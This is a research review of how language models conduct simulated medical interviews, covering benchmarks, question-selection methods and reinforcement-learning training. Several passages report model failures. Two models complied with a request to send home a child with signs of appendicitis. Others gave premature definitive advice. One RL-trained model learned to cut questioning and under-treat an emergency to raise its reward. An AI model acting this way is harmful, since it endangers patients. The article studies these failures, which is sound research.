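Hindsight may also inflate the static scores, because the people who wrote the reports already knew the diagnosis. In the audit by Zhu and colleagues, accuracy rose from 25.4% with arrival records to 45.3% with the history in the discharge summary. The audit did not cover the journal's cases, but it gives reason to doubt that a doctor meeting the patient for the first time could reach the static score, even by asking perfect questions.

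Tests missing from the patient's record put the interviewing model at a disadvantage. If it requests a sensible test that the original doctors never ordered, it uses up a turn and gets no result, which cannot happen in the static setting. *ClinVerse* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model could learn from the pattern of missing tests what the original doctors did not suspect. Its simulator, built from 150,000 hospital cases, uses a trained model to predict a plausible result for any test missing from the record. The predicted results may be wrong, but the simulator never has to refuse a reasonable request. Even so, Chen and colleagues found that gathering evidence remained a major bottleneck, and that collecting more of it did not always improve the diagnosis.

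The size of the loss also depends on what the static prompt contains. In *KlinikeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 333 cases written by clinicians and compared an interview with a prompt that held only intake information, such as the main complaint, its severity and duration, past illnesses and medicines. GPT-5.4 scored 12.9 points higher when it interviewed the patient, because the interview could uncover facts that the prompt lacked. The difference therefore does not measure how much accuracy a model loses when it must gather the facts itself.

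Two DeepSeek models scored far lower in the interview than even with the thin prompt. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 63.9% to 29.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 64.2% to 18.0%. V4 Pro's questions covered 87.8% of the topics that the clinicians considered essential, but it completed all the required actions with the simulator's software tools, such as ordering tests, in only 13.8% of cases. Difficulty with the tools may explain much of the fall, especially since a later model from the same company, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, lost the least accuracy when gathering facts itself in Ravenda and colleagues' test.

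Ravenda and colleagues did not test the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Fang and colleagues included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which diagnosed 87.4% and 90.7% of the cases correctly after an interview. The strongest models can therefore interview well enough to solve most cases of this kind. However, the published comparison with a static prompt covers neither model, so it is unknown how much accuracy they lose by gathering the facts themselves.

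### A correct diagnosis and a complete consultation

The largest models have also taken part in simulated online consultations, where they had to do more than diagnose. In *TeleMedBench*, from November 2026, the doctor model interviews the patient, explains its advice, records orders, referrals and follow-up plans with software tools, and writes a clinical note. Graders mark three areas:

- **Clinical decisions:** the diagnosis, tests, medicines, procedures, referral and follow-up.
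- **Consultation quality:** whether the model dealt with the patient's concerns and gave accurate, consistent advice.
- **Tool use:** whether it used the right tools correctly and wrote a note in the required format.

A consultation passes only if it meets every applicable requirement in all three areas. The table gives the percentage of consultations that passed on the 579 public cases, with each model at its best setting in the main comparison.

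| Requirement | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 80 | 77 | 67 |
| Medicines | 50 | 50 | 43 |
| Follow-up | 57 | 63 | 52 |
| All clinical decisions | 38.1 | 33.5 | 30.2 |
| Consultation quality | 86.3 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Tool use | 57.3 | 67.0 | 87.9 |
| Whole consultation | 19.4 | 21.1 | 23.4 |

Gemini 4 Argon made the right diagnosis in about 80% of consultations but passed fewer than 20% overall. In many, it named the right disease but proposed the wrong medicines or an inadequate follow-up plan, so only 38.1% passed on clinical decisions. Many of those then failed because of a missing tool call or a badly formatted note. If failures in the three areas were unrelated, the expected pass rate would be 0.381 × 0.863 × 0.573, or 18.8%, close to the actual 19.4%.

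A consultation can fail overall without the care being dangerous, because the check on the clinical note tests whether 18 fields contain the right kind of content in the right format, and a medically accurate note can fail it. Claude Opus 5, an earlier Anthropic model, passed on diagnosis in 79% of consultations at its highest setting but overall in only 4.0%, largely because just 17% of its notes met the format. GPT-6 Astra had a weaker diagnosis score than either of the other models in the table but came first overall because it handled the tools and notes reliably. The results for medicines are more worrying clinically, although the physicians' reference plans cannot include every reasonable treatment.

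*TeleMedBench* never gives models all the facts at the start, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy they lose when they must gather the facts themselves. Gemini 4 Argon scored 80% on it, while GLM 5.3 Flash scored 54.4% in Ravenda and colleagues' test. The higher score doesn't show that Gemini 4 Argon interviews better, because many of the simulated patients in *TeleMedBench* volunteer information, the doctor model can read a short pre-visit record, and the graders accept reasonable alternative diagnoses.

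The number of questions mattered more here, and models that asked more tended to make better clinical decisions. GPT-6 Luna asked an average of 8.5 questions per consultation and passed on diagnosis in 39% of cases, while Gemini 4 Argon asked 19.3. But Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, which asked 23.1 questions and wrote much longer replies, made a misleading or potentially harmful medical statement in 8.8% of consultations, compared with 0.2% for GPT-6 Astra, which asked 13.5. These comparisons are between different models, so they do not show that a given model would improve, or make more errors, if it asked more.

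The teaching cases of Liang and colleagues also lack a static setting, but they show that a model can gather the facts and still not give the patient the advice they need. GPT-5.5, the best of the seven models tested, met 60.4% of the teachers' marking criteria. In one case, about a pregnant woman's diet, it took a detailed history and worked out how much she consumed from each source, but it never told her how much fish she could safely eat and didn't answer her last two questions.

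## When do clarifying questions improve a diagnosis, and when do they harm it?

A clarifying question improves a diagnosis when the answer could change the doctor model's conclusion and the model can use it. Otherwise, the question just takes up the patient's time, and it can make the model less accurate than if it had asked nothing. That happened to several models in MediQ, a 2024 test that let them choose between asking and answering. More recent tests also let models hand the patient over to a clinician.

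### How MediQ turns exam questions into consultations

*MEDIQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) starts with multiple-choice exam questions that describe a patient. In one, a 40-year-old woman has trouble falling asleep, a poor appetite and tiredness, and the examinee must choose one of four drugs. The full description adds that she feels hopeless and irritable, cannot concentrate and has lost weight, which suggests depression. From the first three symptoms alone, an ordinary sleeping pill looks as reasonable as a drug for depression.

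The doctor model starts with the question, its answer options, and only the patient's age, sex and main complaint. The simulated patient has the other facts. Because the options are given, the model never has to propose a disease itself, whereas it does in AI Hospital and in Ravenda and colleagues' simulator.

Li and colleagues converted about 1,270 questions from MedQA, a collection based on US medical licensing exams, and 140 skin cases from CRAFT-MD into simulated conversations, called iMedQA and iCraft-MD. Each model also answered the same questions without a conversation, given the full description (the static setting), only the opening facts, or no patient information.

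### The five steps and the measures of confidence

The doctor model in MediQ, which Li and colleagues call the expert system, follows five steps:

1. It writes a short assessment of the patient and notes which facts are missing. It does this only once.
2. It judges whether it knows enough to answer. If it does, it skips to step 5. If not, it abstains, which means that it declines to answer yet.
3. It asks the patient for one specific fact.
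4. The program adds the question and the reply to a running log, and the model returns to step 2.
5. It picks one of the answer options.

Step 2 controls how long the interview lasts, so Li and colleagues compared several versions of it. In the simplest, a single instruction tells the model to answer if it is confident and to ask a question if it is not. The other versions first require the model to judge its confidence explicitly, as a yes or no, a probability between 0 and 1, or a rating on a five-point scale from "very unconfident" to "very confident". For a probability or a rating, the researchers set a threshold, and the model answers only when its confidence is high enough.

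They also tried having the model write a one-sentence reason before it states its confidence, and having it make the judgement several times and take the average, which is a form of self-consistency.

### What happened when models could ask

Averaged across the models and both sets of cases, accuracy with the plain version was 11.3% lower in relative terms than when the same models answered immediately from the opening facts, with no conversation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on iMedQA for two models from that time.

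| Condition | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| No patient information | 36.7 | 46.3 |
| Opening facts, no questions | 45.6 | 58.5 |
| Free to ask, no confidence check | 42.2 | 55.1 |
| Free to ask, best confidence method | 50.2 | 60.9 |
| Full information | 55.8 | 84.7 |

GPT-3.5's score dropped by 3.4 points, a relative drop of 7.4%. Each of its scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so this drop alone would be weak evidence. Llama-3-70B, however, did slightly better on the skin cases when it could ask questions, at 62.1% against 60.7%.

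The best confidence method more than reversed GPT-3.5's loss, raising its score to 50.2, compared with 45.6 from the opening facts alone. With full information the model scored 55.8, so the method recovered 4.6 of the 10.2 points between them, or 45%. Li and colleagues put the share at 51.2%, and rounding cannot explain the difference. Their text also reports a gain of 22.3% over the plain version, while their table gives 19.0%. A best score of about 51 would roughly fit both figures in the text, so the text may describe a different run. For Llama-3-70B, the best method recovered only 2.4 of 26.2 points, or 9%.

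### Why permission to ask lowered accuracy

In most cases the models asked no questions. This explains why they gained little but not why accuracy fell, since a model that asks nothing still has the opening facts.

Li and colleagues looked for the cause in GPT-3.5's conversations. The model often asked for facts that the record did not contain and tended to repeat a question when it got no answer. These exchanges lengthened the log without adding useful information.

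The researchers then edited the logs to remove one suspected cause at a time. Accuracy rose by about 2 points when they removed the unanswerable questions, and by about the same amount when they removed the repeated ones instead. Removing both kinds raised it no further, probably because many questions were both unanswerable and repeated. When they rewrote the conversation as a paragraph of facts and also removed the repetitions, accuracy was 5.7 points above the plain version and 2.3 points above the score from the opening facts alone.

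GPT-3.5's questions therefore produced useful facts, but the model used them poorly when they came as a dialogue. The same weakness could explain part of the shortfall in Ravenda and colleagues' transcript experiment, though the models tested there are much newer and may handle dialogue better.

### How a confidence threshold helps

A stricter threshold made GPT-3.5 ask more questions, and accuracy rose with the number of questions until it levelled off. When Li and colleagues instead set the same number of questions for every patient, accuracy eventually fell as that number increased. Part of the benefit therefore came from adjusting the number of questions to each patient.

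Having the model write out its reasons made its confidence somewhat more accurate, but helped mainly by improving its next question. In one case, the model noted that the patient had not mentioned a history of liver disease, then asked about yellow skin and dark urine. Accuracy fell when the researchers hid such notes from the model as it wrote its question. Averaging several judgements lowered accuracy unless the model gave reasons. The best version combined the five-point scale, a written reason and three repeated judgements.

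The benefit varied with the type of exam question. On the harder, more clinical questions, accuracy rose from 43.4% to 48.3%. In eye medicine it rose from 18.2% to 45.5%, but the sample may have been as small as 11 questions, since those percentages match 2 and 5 correct answers out of 11. In family medicine and psychiatry, the conversation sometimes confused the model.

How high the threshold should be depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a wrong diagnosis costs W, handing the patient over costs H, and the model's diagnosis is right with probability p. Diagnosing then has an expected cost of (1 − p)W, and it is the better choice only if:

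(1 − p)W < H, or p > 1 − H/W

*MeDxAgent* (2026), a later consultation system, normally ends the interview once the model reports at least 95% confidence. By this formula, 95% is the right threshold if a wrong diagnosis is 20 times as bad as a referral and the model is right about 95% of the time when it reports 95% confidence.

### Ask, answer or hand over

MediQ's models could only ask a question or answer. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, October 2026) added a third choice, referral to a clinician, which matters because patients can't supply every missing fact. *ClinAlign* (2026) similarly separates uncertainty that a conversation can resolve from uncertainty that requires an in-person examination or test.

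Yang and Wu used 50 synthetic patients with 49 diseases among them. They showed each model a list of possible diseases and 25%, 50%, 75% or all of a patient's record, which gave 200 situations. They did not tell the model how much of the record was hidden. If it asked a question, it picked one from a list of the hidden items, received the answer from the record, and then had to diagnose or refer the patient.

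The table gives each model's first choice as a percentage of the 200 situations. The last column gives the percentage of complete records for which the model still asked for more information.

| Model | Diagnose | Ask | Refer | Asked despite a complete record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5 | 65.0 | 16.5 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0 | 33.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5 | 21.0 | 25.5 | 2 |

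At least two of the models disagreed in 137 of the 200 situations. Most often, Qwen asked for more information while Gemini and GPT gave a diagnosis. Qwen's requests after it had the complete record are not necessarily errors, because its input didn't indicate that the record was complete, and a real doctor might also have wanted another test. Some of the differences may come from the settings, because GPT ran with reasoning switched off.

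Yang and Wu tested whether Qwen chose useful questions by comparing each one with a question picked at random from the same list, in the 105 situations where Qwen asked and a hidden item was available. Qwen went on to diagnose in 67.6% of these situations after its own question and in 57.1% after the random one. When it did diagnose, it was right 64.8% of the time after its own question and 66.7% after the random one. These differences are too uncertain to be conclusive, but they suggest that a well-chosen question can make a model more likely to give a diagnosis without making its diagnoses more reliable.

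The extra choices did not make Qwen clearly safer. When it could only diagnose or abstain, it made 105 correct and 32 wrong diagnoses. With all three choices, it made 78 correct and 30 wrong diagnoses, referred the patient in 67 situations, and in the remaining 25 asked for information that did not exist. With complete records, wrong diagnoses fell from 9 to 2 out of 50, but half of the 50 situations ended in an unanswerable request and so could not produce any diagnosis.

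Yang and Wu's experiment shows that models behave very differently when given the same evidence. It can't show which model made the best choices, because there was no reference answer for when a model should ask a question or refer the patient.

### Do current models ask when they should?

*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gave 11 models what a patient had disclosed so far and set a correct action for each situation: ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend a non-urgent appointment or send the patient to urgent care. The main test covered 269 situations from 123 cases.

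When the right response was to ask a clarifying question, the models asked one only 19.0% of the time. With a short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action, this rose to 33.5%. The most common error was to recommend a non-urgent appointment before finding out what was wrong.

Some of these failures come from the order of a reply rather than a lack of questions. In one example, a user writes only that they feel dizzy. ChatGPT advises them to lie down, lists when to call an ambulance, explains common causes, and only then asks what the dizziness feels like. Hua and colleagues argue that a dizzy person would struggle to find the next step in such a reply. The grader, GPT-5.5, had to reduce each reply to a single action, and two human reviewers agreed with its choice in 95% and 85% of the 120 replies they checked.

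Models answer much more cautiously when a message sounds dangerous. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested five models on health questions that lacked important details. The models gave overly definite advice in 73% to 96% of cases when the question seemed low-risk, but in only 5% to 36% when it contained signs of an emergency. Alarming symptoms seem to affect the models' answers more than missing information does, even though a mild-sounding message can come from a seriously ill patient who has left something out.

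Instructing the models to seek clarification and escalate urgent cases reduced premature advice by 4 to 8 points across all the health questions. It did not make them ask for clarification when a question already contained enough detail. The newest models in these two tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, now have successors, so the rates may be different now.

Leading models ask more reliably when the task defines what is missing. In *PSEBench* (2026), models classify reports of patient-safety incidents, some of which lack a required fact. The Claude and Gemini models and GPT-5.5 asked about one question per incomplete report. Models specialised in medicine almost never asked. Llama-3.1-8B, a small general model, asked four or more questions about most of the incomplete reports but identified very few of the missing facts.

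Models also abstain more when the exam question includes an option to do so. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found that adding this option helped far more than using a larger model or a more elaborate prompt. Two tests of Anthropic's models are consistent with this. Handler and colleagues removed the right answer from MedQA questions and told the models that they could abstain, but Claude Opus 4.7 still chose a wrong answer 81% of the time. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), abstention was one of the lettered options, and the newer Claude Opus 4.8 chose it in 82 of 100 questions without a right answer. The improvement could come from the option, the newer model or both. However, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, found that models often commit to an answer even with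 this option.

### The costs of asking

Failing to ask clarifying questions can harm a diagnosis. According to *MedClarify* (2026), missing case information can raise diagnostic errors by 10 to 15 percentage points. Early advice can also end a conversation before the patient mentions a fact the diagnosis depends on. But asking questions has drawbacks too, and simulations leave most of them out.

The most obvious harms of asking more questions are lost time and fatigue. *ProbMedTOD* (2026) tells its model to ask only questions that could affect the diagnosis, but allows up to 60. A sick person may answer less carefully as a long interview goes on, or give up before it ends. A simulated patient does neither, so a doctor model can ask a fiftieth question without lowering its score.

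Extra questions can also make the diagnosis worse. *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.6 on simulated patients with up to four conditions at once and made it continue to 20 questions when it would normally have stopped earlier. Its list of diagnoses then included an average of 1.3 correct ones for patients with two conditions and 1.9 for patients with four. The additional questions mostly added wrong diagnoses. GPT-5.6 tended to keep asking about the disease that the opening complaint suggested, so a longer interview gave it few chances to find another.

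A wrong answer from the patient can give false reassurance. Suppose the man with chest pain from the earlier example is unsure whether leaning forward helps, but says yes. Pericarditis then looks more likely and a heart attack less likely, and the model may decide that an ECG can wait. The model does similar harm if it treats an unanswered question as a "no". To prevent this, the system in *Unknown is not normal* (2026) records each fact in a clinical note as present, absent or unknown, and quotes the note as evidence.

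### When to stop asking and send the patient to urgent care

A model should stop asking questions and send the patient to urgent care as soon as the known facts justify it, whatever the remaining answers would be. *Unknown is not normal* applies a similar rule to clinical risk scores, which add up points for a patient's findings. Its program calculates the lowest and highest totals still possible and asks only about facts that could change the decision.

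In an invented example, a score of 4 or more means urgent care. A patient has 5 points, and two unknown findings could each add 0 to 2 more. The total is between 5 and 9 whatever the answers are, so the decision can't change and the program asks nothing further. If the patient had 3 points, the total could be from 3 to 7, and a question would be worthwhile because the answer could change the decision.

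Most symptoms have no such score, but the same reasoning applies. If a dizzy person reports weakness on one side of the body, a possible sign of stroke, Hua and colleagues consider immediate emergency care the right response, whether or not the person skipped a meal.

A model should also stop asking questions if the deciding fact can only come from an examination or test and waiting could be dangerous. If the man with chest pain is at home, nothing he says about how posture affects the pain can safely rule out a heart attack. A chatbot cannot record an ECG, so it should send him to emergency care. In a simulator, the same model can order the ECG at once and continue the interview afterwards.

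To earn a good mark in *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a model normally has to ask at least two or three targeted questions before it recommends a level of care. In an emergency, it can skip extensive questioning as long as it connects the patient's symptoms and history to the urgency.

Models do not yet follow these rules reliably. In Hua and colleagues' test, even with the short safety instruction, the models recommended urgent care in only 75.8% of the situations that required it. GPT-5.5 missed the smallest share of urgent cases (9.8%), but it also recommended professional care in 56.9% of the situations where the patient needed only self-care or another question. Such false alarms send people to crowded emergency departments, where they can delay care for others.

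A model can also identify an emergency and still fail to act on it. In one of Handler and colleagues' cases, a five-year-old has fever and the typical signs of appendicitis, and the user tells the model to write notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied, even though they sometimes named appendicitis as the most likely diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused.

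## How can a model learn to ask better questions?

Ling's experiment with GPT-5.5 showed that a model can recognise a useful fact when given one but still fail to ask for it. Researchers have tried two remedies. One adds a calculation that picks each question during the consultation, without changing the model. The other trains the model on thousands of simulated consultations.

### Expected information gain

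The calculation needs a measure of uncertainty. Information theory has one called entropy, which is counted in bits. If the possible diagnoses have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Two equally likely diagnoses give an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain diagnosis gives 0. The expected information gain of a question is the present entropy minus the average entropy after the answer, with each answer weighted by its probability:

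gain = H(now) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

Suppose the man with chest pain is equally likely to have pericarditis or a heart attack. Suppose also that 90% of patients with pericarditis say leaning forward helps, compared with 10% of patients with a heart attack. A "yes" from him would raise the probability of pericarditis to 90%, and a "no" would raise the probability of a heart attack to 90%. Either answer would reduce the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53 bits. If the percentages were 60% and 40% instead, 0.97 bits would remain and the gain would be only 0.03 bits.

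This rule can be unsafe because it ignores how much harm each disease can do. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the man has a tear in the wall of the aorta, which can kill within hours. The entropy of a 2% chance is only 0.14 bits, so even a question or scan that settles whether he has the tear can gain no more than that. A model that always picks the largest gain would ask about posture first and might never check for the tear.

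A safer rule also accounts for how serious each mistake would be. Suppose confusing two mild illnesses counts as a loss of 10 units and missing the tear as a loss of 1,000. If the mild illnesses are equally likely, guessing between them has an expected loss of 5 units. A question whose answer makes one of them 90% likely reduces this to 1, saving 4 units. Sending the man home without checking for the tear has an expected loss of 0.02 × 1,000, or 20 units. If sending every such patient to hospital would have a greater loss, a test that settles whether there is a tear saves 20 units. The test is therefore worth five times as much as the question about the mild illnesses, although it gains about a quarter as many bits.

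### How MedClarify chooses a question

*MedClarify*, from February 2026, uses information gain to choose questions for patients. The system works with an ordinary language model, Llama 3.3 70B in the main tests, and repeats four steps:

1. **List the candidates.** The model names five specific diseases and gives each a confidence score from 0.1 to 1.
2. **Write possible questions.** Four questions each aim to count against the leading disease and support one of the others. A fifth looks for a disease that is not on the list.
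3. **Choose one.** For each question, the system tells the model to assume that the patient says yes, and then that the patient says no. The model writes a new list of diseases each time. The system uses these lists to score the questions and asks the one with the highest score.
4. **Update the probabilities.** The system applies Bayes' rule, which multiplies each disease's earlier probability by the chance that a patient with that disease would give this answer, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

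The interview ends after ten questions, or earlier if one disease passes 97% or leads the next by more than 85 percentage points.

The score in step 3 combines three quantities:

score = 0.5 × gain + 0.35 × difference + 0.15 × breadth

A question has high difference when "yes" and "no" would lead to unrelated diseases, judged by their chapters in the World Health Organization's classification. Such a question can rule out a whole family of diseases at once. Breadth is high when a question leaves several diseases possible, which helps avoid settling on one too early. This conflicts with gain, which is largest when a single disease has all the probability.

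MedClarify also simplifies the gain by giving "yes" and "no" a weight of one half each, however likely they are. Suppose two diseases are equally likely, and only 1% of patients would say yes to a question, but a yes would settle the diagnosis. The question's true gain is about 0.01 bits, but this formula gives about 0.5. The formula therefore overrates questions that are unlikely to get an informative answer. This could sometimes lead the model to ask about a rare and dangerous disease, but only by accident, because no part of the score measures harm.

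The developers tested the system on 469 cases from three collections. In the hardest test, the doctor model started with only the patient's demographic details and main symptom. The table shows the percentage of cases in which its first-choice diagnosis was correct.

| Arrangement | NEJM Image Challenge | MediQ | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening facts, no questions | 8.7 | 26.0 | 15.2 |
| Ordinary follow-up questions | 28.0 | 41.2 | 44.3 |
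| MedClarify | 36.1 | 46.1 | 48.4 |
| Complete case, no questions | 36.8 | 50.4 | 49.9 |

The paper's headline improvement of about 27 points for MedClarify is over a model that asks no questions. On average, ordinary follow-up questions account for 21 of those points and MedClarify's method for the other 6. Some of the 6 may come from the Bayesian update rather than better questions. The benefit was also smaller with GPT-5.1, a stronger model, which improved from 48.1% to 50.4% on the 129 MediQ cases, or by about three patients.

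In one case, a 50-year-old man had severe pain in his lower chest that had started an hour earlier. With ordinary questioning, the model asked mostly about the heart, the lungs and blood clots, and diagnosed a heart problem. MedClarify asked whether the pain spread to his back, whether he had vomited and whether he had drunk alcohol, and correctly diagnosed an inflamed pancreas. But a real patient with that pain needs an early ECG, regardless of which question would be most informative.

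The simulated patient made the task easier than a real interview. It had the complete case, including laboratory results, and gave one clear fact per answer. The developers acknowledge that real patients are often vague or contradict themselves, so the scores may be too high.

### What BED-LLM adds

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, tested a more careful version of the calculation on the game of 20 Questions. They did not test it on medical cases. Their method uses an equivalent formula for the same gain:

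gain = uncertainty about the answer now − average uncertainty about the answer if the truth were known

By this formula, a good question has an answer that is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict if the truth were known. In one example, a system trying to identify a famous man gains 0.80 bits of information by asking whether he is European. It gains only 0.01 bits by asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal, because even someone who knew his name would struggle to answer. In a consultation, "Do you ever feel tired?" has a similar weakness, because patients with almost any disease might say yes or no.

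The formula also changes what the language model has to estimate. In BED-LLM, the model first lists possible solutions, then estimates how likely each answer would be if a given solution were true. In MedClarify, it does the reverse, assuming an answer and then estimating new probabilities for the diseases. Choudhury and colleagues tried both directions with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It identified a target animal in 93% of games with BED-LLM's direction and 70% with the opposite one. For everyday things, the figures were 64% and 26%. When simply told to ask an informative question, GPT-4o identified the animal in 45% of games and the everyday thing in 34%.

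Switching direction would not necessarily improve MedClarify. Choudhury and colleagues note that the better direction depends on the problem, and MedClarify considers only five diseases at a time.

Correcting the model's list of guesses mattered even more. BED-LLM removes any guess that conflicts with an earlier answer, asks for varied alternatives and gives all remaining guesses equal weight. With uncorrected guesses, GPT-4o's success rate on animals dropped from 93% to 25%.

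These corrections would need changes before anyone used them in medicine. If a patient answers one question wrongly, a strict filter could exclude the right disease for the rest of the interview. Equal weights would also give a rare tumour the same probability as a common infection.

### How REFINE looks for missing evidence

A model can also look for gaps in its evidence without calculating probabilities. Long, Bao and Wei (2026), in *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, built a test called EviMed and a method called REFINE that works this way. REFINE divides the doctor's work among four roles:

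1. A collector questions the simulated patient and orders tests until it judges that it has enough.
2. An organiser turns the findings into a structured summary.
3. A reasoner proposes a diagnosis from the summary.
4. A verifier checks whether the evidence supports that diagnosis. If not, it tells the collector what is missing, and the interview resumes.

EviMed contains 1,000 cases, 200 from each of five sources. It breaks each case into single facts, so researchers can measure coverage, the share of a case's relevant facts that the doctor model obtains. With GPT-5-mini in every role, REFINE raised average coverage from 39.8% to 56.4%, and correct diagnoses from 40.7% to 51.5%. On rare diseases, correct diagnoses rose from 15.5% to 32.0%.

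A much simpler method, in which the model summarizes its finished interview and diagnoses from the summary alone, did almost as well. With this method, GPT-5-mini was right in 51.0% of cases, half a point less than with the verifier, although the verifier did lead to more complete evidence. For the larger of the two Qwen models in the comparison, REFINE scored 39.4%, the summary method 37.6% and a plain interview 32.2%. The summary method's success fits Li and colleagues' finding in MediQ that GPT-3.5 used facts better in a paragraph than in a dialogue.

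Coverage is an imperfect measure of good questioning because it counts every fact equally. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, obtained 50.1% of the relevant facts in a plain interview, more than GPT-5's 43.9%. But it diagnosed only 22.3% of the cases correctly, while GPT-5 diagnosed 56.8%. GPT-5 may have obtained more useful facts, or it may have reasoned better from the ones it had.

Long and colleagues then combined the two strengths by using Qwen2.5-7B as the collector and GPT-5-mini in the other three roles. Accuracy rose to 58.2%, compared with 51.5% when GPT-5-mini filled all four roles and 27.1% when the two models swapped roles. The small model could gather the evidence as long as a stronger model identified what was missing.

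*LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) describes a system for diagnosing machine faults that also chooses questions without calculating a gain. Two parts of the system make separate diagnoses. If they disagree, the system next asks for an observation that would distinguish between the two explanations. If they agree, it looks for a rival explanation that it has not yet challenged.

### How good are the models' own probabilities?

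Information gain is only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it. MedClarify argues that the confidence scores need only put the diseases in a sensible order. A sensible order is enough to pick a final diagnosis, but information gain also depends on the probabilities themselves. Probabilities of 90% and 10% have an entropy of 0.47 bits, while 60% and 40%, in the same order, have 0.97 bits.

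An overconfident model underestimates the remaining uncertainty, so every question appears nearly useless and the interview can end too soon. A disease missing from the list of possible diagnoses is given no probability, so a question's score doesn't include the benefit of finding that disease. MedClarify's exploratory question is a partial remedy.

Choudhury and colleagues found that models put far too much confidence in a few possibilities and often suggested ones that earlier answers had ruled out. This got worse as the conversation got longer.

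With ordinary questions, the model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points. MedClarify reduced the average gap to 16 points, which is a large improvement, but a gap of that size is still too large for a rule that ends the interview at 97% confidence.

### Training on simulated consultations

Training aims to make good questioning part of the model, so that it needs no separate calculation during the consultation. Most of the recent systems use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. A common version, group relative policy optimisation, works as follows:

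1. The doctor model interviews the same simulated patient several times. It chooses its words partly at random, so the interviews differ.
2. A grader scores each interview.
3. The training program compares each score with the group's average. It adjusts the model so that the questions and decisions in above-average interviews become more likely, and those in below-average interviews less likely.
4. The process repeats with new patients.

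Suppose the model interviews the man with chest pain eight times. Three interviews end with the right diagnosis and score 1, and the other five score 0. The average score is 0.375, and training reinforces everything the model did in the three interviews that scored above it. That includes the question about posture, but also any pointless questions the model asked.

### Learning from examples and from stored lessons

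AMIE, Google's research system for medical conversations, first learned from examples instead of scores. Its developers created these examples through self-play, in which language models play both doctor and patient. Qu, Xu and colleagues report in *A Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent Framework Emulating Standardized Patients* that the simulated patients came from structured profiles in the literature, and that the doctor model was trained to imitate the conversations.

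Imitation can teach a model what a good question looks like, but only one reply at a time. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) argue that imitation cannot teach a model when to stop taking a history and move on to tests, because that depends on the whole encounter. A related method, ALFA, trains models on preferences between questions and, according to Marozzo and Liò, rewards qualities such as clarity, relevance to the diagnosis and whether a patient could answer.

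Doctor agents can also improve without any change to the underlying model. In Agent Hospital, a simulated hospital from 2024, the agents treat simulated patients, store successful cases and lessons from their mistakes, and look up the relevant entries when a similar patient arrives.

Shi and colleagues use a more structured version of this idea. Their system sorts its lessons into general principles, common patterns and individual cases, and keeps warnings from failures as well as advice from successes. With Qwen3-8B, it averaged 81.1% on written medical questions, compared with 77.8% for MDAgents, a system in which several models discuss a case. But these questions gave the model all the facts at the start, so the result doesn't show whether stored lessons improve an interview. Wei and colleagues' interviews with Claude 3.5 Sonnet are better evidence on this. In them, stored advice improved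 the choice of examinations far more than the diagnoses.

### Rewarding the diagnosis or each useful question

Rewarding only the final diagnosis is simple, but it cannot distinguish a careful interview from a lucky guess. Ravenda and colleagues favour rewarding each useful question instead.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) compared the two approaches by training MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, on invented patients with chest or abdominal pain. A simple program played the patient and reported whether each of 18 findings was present. Because the researchers had set all the probabilities, they could calculate the best possible sequence of questions.

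The basic reward was the value of the final decision minus 0.03 for each question. A decision worth 0.90 after three questions would therefore score 0.81. The second version added credit for each answer that reduced the uncertainty about how ill the patient was:

reward = value of decision − 0.03 × questions + λ × Σ (H before answer − H after answer)

The factor λ sets how much the credit counts. Over a whole interview, the reductions in entropy add up to the starting entropy minus the final entropy, because the intermediate values cancel. The credit is therefore a bonus for finishing with little uncertainty. If an answer raises the chance of a deadly disease from 2% to 30%, uncertainty goes up and the model temporarily loses credit. It can earn the credit back by asking more questions until it has confirmed the disease or ruled it out.

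The researchers then tested all the models on 60 new patients, using only the basic reward. "Near-ideal" is the share of the 35 moderate-risk patients for whom at least one of 12 attempts came close to the best possible score.

| Training | Questions per patient | Average score | Near-ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.251 | 26% |
| Reward for the decision only | 1.8 | 0.285 | 38% |
| Decision plus question credit | 2.1 | 0.313 | 67% |

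The best possible questioner would have asked 3.8 questions on average. Rewarding only the decision raised the model's score partly by teaching it to ask fewer questions. In one emergency, the model most often asked a single question and admitted the patient to hospital, although four findings would have justified emergency treatment. Rewarding useful questions helped, mainly with moderate-risk patients, but the model still asked too few. The test included only two high-risk patients, which is not enough to show which reward is safer.

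Too much credit made the model ask too many questions. In a separate task on dosing blood-thinning drugs, the ideal was about three questions. The model asked an average of 1.2 questions when λ was 0.03, 2.7 when it was 0.1, and 4.1 when it was 0.2, which also gave the lowest average score. The right setting depends on the task, so developers cannot copy it from one kind of consultation to another.

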